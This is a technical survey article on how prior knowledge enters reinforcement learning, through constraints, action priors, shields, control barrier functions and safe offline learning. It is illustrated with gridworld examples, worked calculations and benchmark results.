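# Prior knowledge in reinforcement learning: constraints, world models, human guidance and language, and what each costs

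## How reinforcement learning works and where prior knowledge can enter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. In the basic method, it starts with no knowledge of its task, so it has to learn by trial that walls are solid and cliffs are bad. Prior knowledge, or a prior, is anything the agent has from a source other than its own trials on the task, such as an engineer's rule, a recording of an expert, a model of how the world behaves, or a page of a manual. A good prior reduces the number of trials and the damage they do, but somebody has to do the work of supplying it.

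### States, rewards and values

Researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s'\mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

Island Navigation, one of the test problems in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), is a very small example. A robot on an island, drawn as a grid eight cells wide and six high, can move left, right, up or down. It loses 1 point for each step and gains 50 for reaching the goal. Stepping into the water breaks the robot and ends the episode. An episode also ends at the goal or after 100 steps. The shortest route takes four moves, for a total of 46 points.

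The reward includes no extra penalty for entering the water. In the code, DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, drowning subtracts 50 from a hidden score that the agent never receives. The agent gets only the usual −1, and the episode ends. A robot that moves right three times and drowns totals −3, while one that wanders for 100 steps and stays dry totals −100. Until the agent has found the goal, drowning early therefore looks like the better plan. MASA's *Island Navigation*, a port to another software library, puts the −50 into the visible reward, which reveals the penalty that is hidden in the original. Constraints, human advice and language-model rewards are different ways to give the agent information that the reward leaves out.

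The agent's policy, $\pi(a\mid s)$, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the total reward of an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The value function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. On the island, with no discounting and perfect play after the first move, going down or left from the start is worth 46, bumping into the wall above is worth 45, and going right is worth 44. Stepping from the shore into the water is worth −1.

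An agent that knew these numbers would pick the action with the highest one. Because it has to estimate them, it must explore, which means trying actions whose value it does not know. The most common method, ε-greedy, picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the highest estimated value. Leike and colleagues trained two well-known algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Rainbow started by choosing every action at random and reduced the random share to 1% over 900,000 steps. Both algorithms learned to reach the goal, and both stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning.

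The environment provided the robot's current distance from the nearest water as a warning, but neither algorithm could use it. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes an agent that received this distance as part of its observation, in a variant with a visible penalty for drowning. That agent linked short distances to low values, explored efficiently and found the best policy. Without the distance, the penalty discouraged exploration and the agent settled on a worse route. Prior knowledge therefore helps only if the learning algorithm has a way to use it.

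### What ignorance costs

Suppose a task has four actions and rewards only one exact sequence of ten steps. Random play succeeds on average once in $4^{10}$ tries, or about a million. If the agent has a prior that puts probability 0.7 on the correct action at each step, its chance of success rises to $0.7^{10}\approx 0.028$, about one in 35. The expected number of tries still grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, but with a much smaller base. At twenty steps, random play succeeds about once in a trillion tries, and the agent with the prior succeeds about once in 1,250.

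By the same arithmetic, mistakes in the prior sharply reduce the chance of success. If the prior is right at nine steps but gives the correct action a probability of only 0.1 at the tenth, the chance of success drops to about one in 250. If it gives the correct action only 0.1 at all ten steps, the agent succeeds once in ten billion tries, far less often than it would with no prior.

People rarely start a new task without prior knowledge, and Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much it helps them in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. In a first test, forty people finished a simple platform game without instructions in under a minute, with about 3,000 key presses. When the researchers redrew the same game with meaningless textures, another forty people needed about two minutes and 6,500 presses. A reinforcement-learning agent built to seek out novelty took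 about 4 million actions on either version, because it had no prior knowledge of what the original textures represented.

The main experiment used a larger game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door. The team redrew the game to remove one kind of visual knowledge at a time, kept the layout and reward the same, and recruited 120 new players for each version.

| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Distinct states visited |
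|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Familiar-looking ladders that need an odd key sequence | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects and ladders shown as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Textures that hide what one can stand on or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures (enemies as coins, the key as spikes) | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Hidden footing, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
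| Decoy blocks that hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| No visual clues to objects, meaning, footing or similarity | about 20 | about 40 | about 9 times the original |

The most general knowledge was the most valuable. Knowing that distinct-looking things are worth a visit, and that things that look alike behave alike, helps more than knowing that a key opens a door. Players also took longer with misleading pictures than with blank ones, so false knowledge was worse than none. The last row probably understates the difficulty, since many players gave up and the researchers had to raise the pay to keep the rest.

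To check whether the altered games were just harder to see, Dubey and colleagues ran their agent on altered versions of the small game. Three of the four changes made no significant difference to its performance. Removing visual similarity nearly doubled the number of actions it took. The researchers attributed this to the agent's convolutional network, which treats similar patches of an image alike and so gives even a "blank" agent a prior.

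The best agents no longer show the gap between 3,000 actions and 4 million, in part because they start with prior knowledge. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is a set of new games without instructions, designed to differ from existing games and to require only basic knowledge of things such as objects and space. *Schema* (2026), an agent built on the language model Claude Fable 5, finished all 25 public games with 57% of the actions that first-time human players used. The same model in an ordinary coding set-up finished 14, so its broad knowledge was not enough without software to apply it. The action count also excludes the model's earlier training on text.

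### Why better exploration cannot replace knowledge

An agent that drowns on the island loses only that episode, because the next one starts afresh. Much of the theory similarly assumes ergodicity, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, dropped that assumption. Their agent lives through a single history $h$ with no restarts, receives rewards between 0 and 1, and may be in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. It is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, with probability 1,

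$$V^{*}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}(h_{<t})\to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty .$$

Here $V^{\pi}$ is the expected discounted future reward of the agent's policy given its history so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $V^{*}$ is the highest such value any policy could achieve from the same point. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap vanish on average over time. Neither requirement looks excessive, since both compare the agent with the best policy from its current situation. An agent stuck in a pit counts as optimal if it does as well as any policy could from there.

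The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven: the agent's value never approaches 1, so the agent can never expect near-maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent and any event, with probability 1 the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means that after some time the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring the event about with even a small fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, then either the agent is destroyed or it reaches a condition in which nothing it does could destroy it. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because for an agent in the real world it would mean a huge loss of ability. For weakly optimal agents, opportunities for destruction may still recur in the second outcome, but their frequency falls to zero.

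The proof uses a lemma named "Try Everything". Suppose the agent tries some course of action $n$ times and then gives it up for good. There is a computable environment, identical to the true one so far, in which one more attempt would bring maximal reward forever. An agent with a guarantee for every computable environment must therefore keep trying everything, infinitely often. If one of these courses of action destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time, its chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

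The theorem rules out any exploration scheme that is both safe and eventually optimal in every computable environment. It doesn't predict what will happen to any particular robot, because it sets no timescale and practical agents have no guarantee over all computable environments. Cohen and colleagues give up optimality and propose an alternative agent, Mentee, which never explores by itself but hands control to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot from doing so. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and stops handing over control. Its knowledge of what is dangerous has to come from the mentor, so the designers must be able to trust the mentor.

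### Entry points

A designer can add prior knowledge through the parts of a decision process. On the island, the designer could remove the actions that lead into the water, subtract 50 from the visible reward for drowning, start the agent with a policy that mostly heads down towards the goal, or supply a model that predicts that water ends the episode. The designer could also supply data from recorded trips that stayed dry.

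*RLang* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Spiegel and colleagues, 2023) introduces a small programming language that covers the first four. In one test, the agent received a description of the moves, walls and rewards of a grid with lava pits, and used it to work out initial values for its actions before taking a step. It earned high returns early in training. In another test, Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A four-line policy that pushes the car whichever way it is already rolling averaged a score of −119, short of the −110 that counts as solving the task. The knowledge need not be complete, since the agent can learn the rest.

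García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sorted external knowledge by how the agent uses it. Initial knowledge gives the agent a better starting point for exploration. For example, the winner of a 2009 helicopter-control competition started its search from neural networks that copied error-free controllers. An agent can instead derive a whole policy offline from a finite set of demonstrations, without risky trials. A teacher can also give advice while the agent learns, either when the agent asks or when the teacher sees the need. The survey puts constraints in a separate branch because they change what the agent tries to maximise, not only how it explores.

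### Staying close to a prior

Many methods give the agent an action prior $p(a)$, a probability distribution over actions, and let experience pull the policy away from it at a price. The price is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)=\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)} .$$

It is zero when the two agree everywhere and infinite if $\pi$ gives any weight to an action that $p$ rules out. In a single state, the agent then maximises

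$$\sum_a \pi(a)Q(a)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_a\pi(a)=1 ,$$

where $\alpha>0$ sets how expensive departures are. The appendix of *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the standard solution. Add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(a)$ to zero:

$$Q(a)-\alpha\left(\log\frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)}+1\right)+\lambda=0 .$$

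Solving for $\log\pi(a)$ gives $\log p(a)+Q(a)/\alpha$ plus a constant, and therefore

$$\pi(a)=\frac{p(a)\exp(Q(a)/\alpha)}{\sum_b p(b)\exp(Q(b)/\alpha)} .$$

Suppose an agent has three actions with prior $(0.7,\,0.2,\,0.1)$ and values $(0,\,1,\,0)$, so the prior favours the first action but the second is best. At $\alpha=1$ the weights are 0.7, $0.2e\approx0.54$ and 0.1, and the second action has a probability of about 0.40. At $\alpha=0.25$ its weight is $0.2e^{4}\approx10.9$ and its probability is about 0.93. A large $\alpha$ therefore suits a trustworthy prior, while a small one lets evidence override the prior quickly. An action with a prior of zero keeps a probability of zero at any $\alpha$. This is useful for ruling out a dangerous action, such as a step into deep water, but it stops the agent from reaching the goal if the excluded action was the only way there.

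*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the formula keeps the same form at each step of a multi-step task, where $Q$ counts future rewards minus future KL penalties. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007. Researchers fine-tuning language models later largely rediscovered this work.

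### Kinds of cost

Adding prior knowledge to a reinforcement learning system can require expertise, human time, data and computing. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues observe that the person who writes the learning algorithm usually has to code the background knowledge as well, and Leike and colleagues call the explicit listing of every safety constraint "labor-intensive and brittle". Demonstrating a task, rating behavior or supervising an agent takes people hours, even when it requires no special skill. Training a model takes recorded experience and machine time, and consulting one at every step takes more machine time.

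The fifth is lost return, the reward an agent forgoes because its prior steers it away from a larger one. Dubey and colleagues built a game with a princess in plain view and further rewards in hidden places. All thirty human players went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward.

The last is harm when the prior is wrong, as with the players who mistook enemies for coins. An agent may be slow to notice the error because the prior also determines what it tries next. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) describes this in language models that play unfamiliar games, where once the model has misread the goal, each action reinforces the misreading.

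## Constraints on what the agent may do

The robot on the island drowned so often because its reward carried almost no information about the water. One remedy is to add a cost signal, a number separate from the reward that records harm or rule-breaking at each step. On the island, it could be 1 for a step into the water and 0 for anything else. The designer sets a limit on the total cost, and the agent collects as much reward as it can within that limit. A stricter approach blocks forbidden actions before they take effect, as a human supervisor can also do.

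### Reward within a budget

A constrained Markov decision process is an ordinary decision process with a cost function $c(s,a)$ and a limit $d$ added. If $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected return of a policy and $J_c(\pi)$ its expected total cost, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d .$$

Suppose a delivery robot can choose between two routes. The risky one has return 10 and cost 1, the safe one has return 6 and cost 0, and the budget for expected cost is 0.3. If the robot takes the risky route with probability $p$, its expected return is $6+4p$ and its expected cost is $p$. The best choice within the budget is $p=0.3$, which gives an expected return of 7.2. This policy satisfies the constraint, which limits only the average cost, but it causes harm in 30% of episodes.

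The usual way to solve such a problem is to put a price $\lambda\ge 0$, called a Lagrange multiplier, on each unit of cost over the budget:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi)-d\bigr).$$

For the two routes, the expression inside is $6+4p-\lambda(p-0.3)$, or $6+0.3\lambda+(4-\lambda)p$. When $\lambda<4$, the robot does best with $p=1$, and the expression equals $10-0.7\lambda$. When $\lambda>4$, it does best with $p=0$, and the expression equals $6+0.3\lambda$. The two lines meet at their lowest point, $\lambda=4$, where the value is 7.2, the same as the constrained optimum. This multiplier is also the rate at which the return rises with the budget, so raising the budget by 0.01 would raise the return by 0.04.

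In a real task nobody knows the right price beforehand, so the algorithm learns it. It trains the policy for a while on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, then adjusts the price by

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size, and repeats. The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under.

These alternating updates tend to overshoot. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0, $\eta=0.5$, and the robot switches to its best route after every change in $\lambda$. It takes the risky route for twelve rounds, each adding 0.35 to $\lambda$, until $\lambda$ reaches 4.2. It then switches to the safe route, and $\lambda$ falls by 0.15 a round. Two rounds later $\lambda$ is 3.9 and the robot switches back. From then on it alternates between one risky round and two or three safe ones. Over many rounds it takes the risky route about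 30% of the time, but no single policy along the way is the 30% mixture, and every risky one is far over budget.

Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, attribute the oscillations in real training runs to the same mechanism, although a neural network changes more gradually than this robot. Once the policy is within budget, the multiplier falls, reward dominates the updates again, and the policy gradually exceeds the budget again. They also suspect a second cause. The agent learns its estimates of future reward mostly outside the safe region or at its edge, so those estimates may be wrong inside it.

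### Why one large penalty is not a constraint

If the penalty subtracted from the reward for each unit of cost is fixed rather than adjusted, nothing steers the delivery robot towards 30%. A penalty of 3.9 makes the risky route better every time, and a penalty of 4.1 makes it worse every time. At exactly 4, the robot is indifferent between the routes. A very large penalty comes close to setting a budget of zero, which is a different problem.

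A penalty also has to be set in units of reward. If the return of the risky route rises from 10 to 12, a robot with a penalty of 5 switches from never taking it to always taking it, but a robot with a budget of 0.3 still takes it 30% of the time. A designer can set a budget knowing only how much harm is tolerable, but setting a penalty also requires knowing how much reward the harmful behavior would bring.

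*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports this problem in a simulated four-legged robot. The robot earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred cost for leaving a region narrower than the circle. With a penalty coefficient of 1, it pursued the reward and incurred massive costs. With a coefficient of 5, it kept costs down but never learned to earn any reward.

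### Constrained Policy Optimization

A Lagrangian method guarantees a policy within the constraint limit only once training has converged. Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every policy during training close to the limit by updating the policy in small steps.

The algorithm first runs the current policy $\pi_k$ and records what happens. From these records it estimates the advantage $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, which is how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. Here $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the current policy. The algorithm estimates a cost advantage $A_c$ in the same way.

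It then looks for a better policy without running any candidates. For this it uses a surrogate objective, which takes the states from the old recordings and the actions from the candidate:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\bigl[A(s,a)\bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\bigl[A_c(s,a)\bigr]\le d,\quad \overline{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta .$$

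The surrogate is accurate only if the candidate would visit roughly the same states as the old policy. The last condition therefore keeps the average KL divergence between the two policies below a small number $\delta$. The policies that satisfy this condition form the trust region.

For a large network, this problem is still too hard to solve exactly, so CPO uses linear approximations of the reward and cost and a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence. This leaves a small problem with a known solution. The solution includes a multiplier that CPO computes from scratch at every update, so the multiplier does not lag behind the current policy. CPO then shortens the step, if necessary, until the new policy meets the constraint, as estimated from the recorded data.

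Sometimes a bad step leaves the policy so far over its cost limit that no policy within the trust region meets the limit. CPO then ignores the reward and takes a recovery step, the one that reduces cost fastest.

Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far a solution of the surrogate problem can exceed the limit:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

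where $\epsilon_c$ is the largest size, over all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. The bound is loose. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$ the second term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_c$. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total can never exceed 100 anyway, so the bound is informative only when $\epsilon_c$ is below about 0.07. It also assumes exact advantages, while the algorithm has only estimates from samples. The case for CPO has to rest mainly on experiments.

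The 2017 experiments simulated a point mass, the four-legged robot and a simple humanoid. The tasks were the circle and gathering apples while avoiding bombs. CPO brought the cost almost exactly to the limit in the simple environments and close to it in the others. A Lagrangian method with the same kind of trust region usually ended within the limit, but during training its cost went over the limit or stayed needlessly far below it. On the circle task, its cost spiked around iteration 350, when the four-legged robot learned to run and the multiplier could not rise fast enough. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations for the point mass but could substantially reduce its return.

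CPO has its own weakness when the cost budget is zero. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) shows this with a two-state example that amounts to a robot at the foot of a bridge. On the bridge, the robot can walk straight on and collect a reward, or turn and fall off. The best policy is to step onto the bridge and always walk straight. An untrained robot sometimes turns, so stepping onto the bridge raises its expected cost, and CPO's recovery step never makes it more likely to step on. The robot therefore learns to avoid the bridge before it can learn to cross safely, and its initial chance of stepping on limits its final return.

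SB-TRPO, a method by Wagner and colleagues, requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region, 75% in their main experiments, and uses the remaining freedom to raise reward. They proved that an idealised version converges to the best zero-cost policy, if one exists, in any task with finitely many states and actions.

### Limiting the chance of a bad episode

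A budget on average cost suits battery use or wear, where occasional excess is harmless. For a collision, the designer would rather limit how often it happens. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, replace CPO's constraint by

$$\Pr(C>\ell)\le\varepsilon ,$$

where $C$ is the total cost of an episode, $\ell$ a cost limit and $\varepsilon$ the tolerated share of episodes above it.

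The obvious way to enforce this is to count the episodes that exceed the limit. With a target of 2%, a batch of 100 episodes contains about two of them, so the count is noisy, and it gets noisier as the target gets stricter. Tangri and Calliess use Cantelli's inequality instead, which needs only the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the total cost. It implies that the constraint holds whenever

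$$\Bigl(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}-1\Bigr)\sigma^2\le(\ell-\mu)^2\quad\text{and}\quad\mu\le\ell .$$

Every episode with some cost helps estimate the mean and variance, so the estimates stay usable at strict targets as long as costs are common. Because the inequality holds for any distribution of costs, it can restrict the agent more than the target requires. With $\varepsilon=0.02$ and $\ell=0.5$, the delivery robot could take the risky route in 2% of episodes, for a return of 6.08, but Cantelli's condition limits it to about 0.5%, for a return of 6.02.

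Their algorithm, Canary, otherwise follows CPO, but it recovers in stages. If the average cost can't be brought under the limit within the trust region, Canary lowers the average cost. If the limit can be met there but Cantelli's condition can't, it moves the policy toward meeting the condition. It optimizes reward only when both can be met.

Tangri and Calliess tested it on a four-legged robot with a limited battery (EcoAnt), a robot that must reach a goal among hazards (PointGoal) and a small grid with icy tiles (IcyLake). The tolerated share was 2%. CPO used the direct count as its cost, and CVaR-CPO limited the average cost of the worst 2% of episodes. The figures are averages over the second half of training, with 30 runs per method.

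| Task | Method | Episodes over the limit | Runs that met the 2% target | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| PointGoal | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| IcyLake | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |

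Canary was the safest of the three methods on all three tasks, but it also earned the least reward on each. On EcoAnt, an unconstrained agent earned a reward of 1,321, sixteen times as much as Canary, but exceeded the limit in 69% of episodes. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO met the target in as many runs as Canary and earned more reward.

Some of Canary's safety comes from the slack in Cantelli's inequality. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every run ended with Cantelli's condition unmet, though most met the actual target. A less cautious formula could easily have understated the risk. Tangri and Calliess calculated that a bell curve with the same mean and variance would have done so on EcoAnt by a factor of two million.

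### Results on Safety-Gymnasium

Safety-Gymnasium is the standard benchmark for these methods. OpenAI built the original, Safety Gym, in 2019, and other researchers later extended it. In its navigation tasks, a simulated robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push objects while avoiding hazards. In its velocity tasks, a walking or swimming robot has to move forward without exceeding a speed limit. Many papers allow an average cost of 25 per episode.

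Wagner and colleagues set the limit to zero and trained eleven methods for 20 million steps each on the harder versions of the navigation tasks. They reported how many episodes had no violations, and the average return counting any episode with a violation as zero. The table gives both figures for CPO, SB-TRPO, and Lagrangian versions of TRPO and PPO, two common training algorithms.

| Task | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | SB-TRPO |
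|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99%, 0.96 | 81%, 11 | 86%, 7.5 | 99%, 7.5 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100%, 880 | 60%, 72 | 58%, 510 | 100%, 860 |
| Car Push | 93%, −1.3 | 89%, −0.19 | 65%, −0.13 | 71%, 0.38 |
| Point Goal | 86%, −1.3 | 79%, 0.09 | 47%, 1.3 | 68%, 1.6 |
| Car Goal | 82%, −0.73 | 75%, 0.23 | 45%, 1.2 | 66%, 1.4 |

CPO was fairly safe on every task, but its return was negative on the last three, where it had learned little beyond avoiding violations. SB-TRPO earned a positive return on every task, but had violations in about a third of episodes on the two goal tasks. The safest method on those two tasks, a variant of CPO, still had violations in 11 or 12% of episodes, and its return was also negative.

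The Lagrangian methods have particular difficulty with a cost limit of zero. Costs are never negative, so the policy is never below the limit and the multiplier can never fall. If the multiplier starts too low, the agent keeps causing harm for a long time, and if it gets too high, it stays there.

Liu and colleagues worked with positive limits and tried to stop the oscillation. During training, their method samples small changes to the policy's proposed action. If one of them would reduce the excess cost, according to the learned cost estimate, the method pulls the policy towards it. A second multiplier sets the strength of the pull. It rises while the policy needs correction and never falls, so the pull returns at full strength if the policy exceeds the limit again.

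With the cost limit at 25, adding this to SAC-Lagrangian, a method that reuses old experience, cut the average cost on the Walker2d velocity task from 27.1 to 1.5 and raised the return from 921 to 2,831. On the easier version of the point-robot goal task, the cost fell from 21.3 to 12.6 and the return rose from 20.6 to 25.6. CPO reached a return of only 7.1 on that task in the same 3 million steps, though it may need more steps to settle. On the button task, however, the return fell from 32.6 to 29.4 as the cost fell from 26.9 to 14.4.

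These figures are averages, and the limit also applies to the average cost. On the goal task, the average cost of 12.6 has a standard deviation of 16.7 across test episodes. Costs that all fell between 0 and 25 could not vary that much around that average, so some episodes must have exceeded the limit. Lowering the limit from 25 to 5 reduced the return on the same task from 25.6 to 18.7.

Wagner and colleagues conclude that even SB-TRPO should run behind a separate safeguard once it is in use.

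### Action masks and shields

A safeguard of this kind checks every action before the agent takes it. The simplest is an action mask, a list of the actions allowed in each state. If $m(s,a)$ is 1 for an allowed action and 0 for a forbidden one, the masked policy is

$$\pi_m(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,m(s,a)}{\sum_b \pi(b\mid s)\,m(s,b)} .$$

On the island, a mask that rules out every step from the shore into the water would prevent all drowning from the first trial, without a cost signal or any experience of harm. But a mask prevents harm only from the actions it lists, and the list is harder to write when danger builds up over several steps. A car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge, so the mask has to forbid actions that do no immediate harm.

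*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) described how to automatically compute such a list, called a shield. The engineer supplies a simplified model that covers every way the real environment might behave, and a safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen.

Their worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second and, when the inlet valve is open, flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch. The algorithm combines these rules and the model into a game with 602 states, in which an opponent picks the worst flows the model allows. It then finds the states from which the controller can stay safe forever, whatever the opponent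 does. The shield allows an action only if that action is sure to lead to one of these states.

For the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve above level 93. Three seconds at 2 litres per second add 6 litres, which takes the tank from 93 to 99, still below the limit, but from 94 it could reach 100. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4, because three seconds with the valve closed can drain 3 litres.

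A shield can act before the agent chooses, as an action mask that lists the safe actions, or afterward, by replacing an unsafe choice with a safe one. The second kind works with an agent that has already been trained, but an agent trained with it may never learn to avoid unsafe actions by itself, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the rule holds at every step, during training and afterwards, provided the real environment never does anything the model excludes. They also proved that the shield blocks no more than it must, given the model. A vaguer model therefore makes the shield more restrictive. If the engineer knew only that the inflow is at most 5 litres per second, the shield would have to forbid opening the valve when the level is above 84.

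In their experiments, the shields took about two seconds or less to compute and did not hurt learning. A simulated car learned to drive around a block faster with a shield than without one and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game Seaquest, a shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing the score. These were small problems with simple rules. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main drawback is that a shield needs an approximate model of what is unsafe. They argue that this need is unavoidable, much as Cohen and colleagues found that safe exploration needs a mentor.

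### Control barrier functions

Robots and vehicles move continuously, and a finite game is an awkward description of them. Control engineers use a barrier function instead. They choose a function $h(x)$ of the state $x$ that is positive when the system is safe, zero at the boundary and negative outside. For a system that moves according to $\dot x=f(x)+B(x)u$, where $u$ is the control input, $h$ is a control barrier function if in every state some available input satisfies

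$$\nabla h(x)^{\top}\bigl(f(x)+B(x)u\bigr)\ge-\alpha\,h(x),$$

with $\alpha>0$. The left side is the rate at which the safety margin changes. The margin may shrink, but ever more slowly as it gets smaller, and at the boundary it may not shrink at all.

A safety filter takes the action the agent proposes and finds the closest one that satisfies this condition. With this filter, a system that starts in the safe set always stays there, as *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* explains in its 2026 summary of the method.

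The version for separate time steps, which *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses, is easy to work through. With a gain $s$ between 0 and 1, the condition is

$$h(x_{t+1})\ge(1-s)\,h(x_t).$$

Suppose a robot is 4 metres from a wall, $h$ is its distance from the wall, and $s=0.5$. The agent proposes a step of 3 metres, but the filter allows at most half the remaining distance, so the robot moves 2 metres. The next steps can be at most 1 metre, then 0.5, and the robot never touches the wall. With $s=1$, the filter would allow the full 3 metres and intervene only to prevent contact. The smaller value of $s$ slows the robot, which needs six steps to reach a point 10 centimetres from the wall with $s=0.5$ and two with $s=1$.

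This robot can stop at will, but a car needs room to brake. A car travelling at 10 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second each second, needs 10 metres to stop. If it is 6 metres from the wall, it will crash even though its distance is still positive. A correct barrier has to subtract the stopping distance, which gives $6-10=-4$ and places the car outside the safe set. Finding a valid barrier by analysis is generally difficult for complicated machines.

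The filter may also have no safe action available. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, study cases in which the safety condition requires more than the motors or brakes can deliver, and give tests that detect this beforehand for linear systems. A filter that works perfectly can still stop the machine from doing its job. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses systems that come to rest in the wrong place, circle endlessly or move away without limit. For example, a robot with an obstacle between it and its goal may halt in front of the obstacle because the filter cancels every push forward.

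Even so, a filter does not have to reduce the agent's final performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training behind a sufficiently permissive filter leads, in the long run, to the same performance as training directly under the hard constraint, though the agent still loses any reward that requires breaking the safety rule. In its experiments on Safety-Gymnasium, approximate filters sharply reduced or eliminated violations during training and matched or beat the constrained methods.

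### What constraints cost

Every method here needs harm to be defined correctly. An agent with a constraint against entering water but none against trampling flowerbeds will trample them whenever that saves a step. In robotics, harm is often defined by a distance or a speed, but it is much harder to define in other fields. Some researchers let the designer describe it in ordinary language. The limit on harm also needs to be set carefully. When Wagner and colleagues raised it from 0 to 15, the older methods became much less safe on the easier tasks and gained little reward.

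Shields and barrier functions also need a model of how the environment behaves, which an expert has to write and check. Lagrangian methods, CPO and Canary don't need this model, but their agents violate constraints during training because they learn which actions are unsafe by trying them. Wagner and colleagues assume that training takes place in a simulator, where violations hurt nobody.

Training on recorded data is another way to avoid live violations, but safe recordings contain little information about danger. An operator who collects data with a real robot stops it before it hits anything, so the last recorded state looks safe even though the robot would have crashed a moment later. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) removed all violations from the training data for 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. FISOR, a method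 designed for hard constraints, did not produce a safe agent on any of them.

Their remedy, PROCO, uses a language model to turn a written description of the danger into a cost function that is deliberately too strict. The researchers check this function against 100 real unsafe samples per task. A learned dynamics model then extends the recorded episodes by a few imagined steps, and PROCO keeps the continuations that end in a violation. With these continuations added, FISOR was safe on 15 of the 17 tasks.

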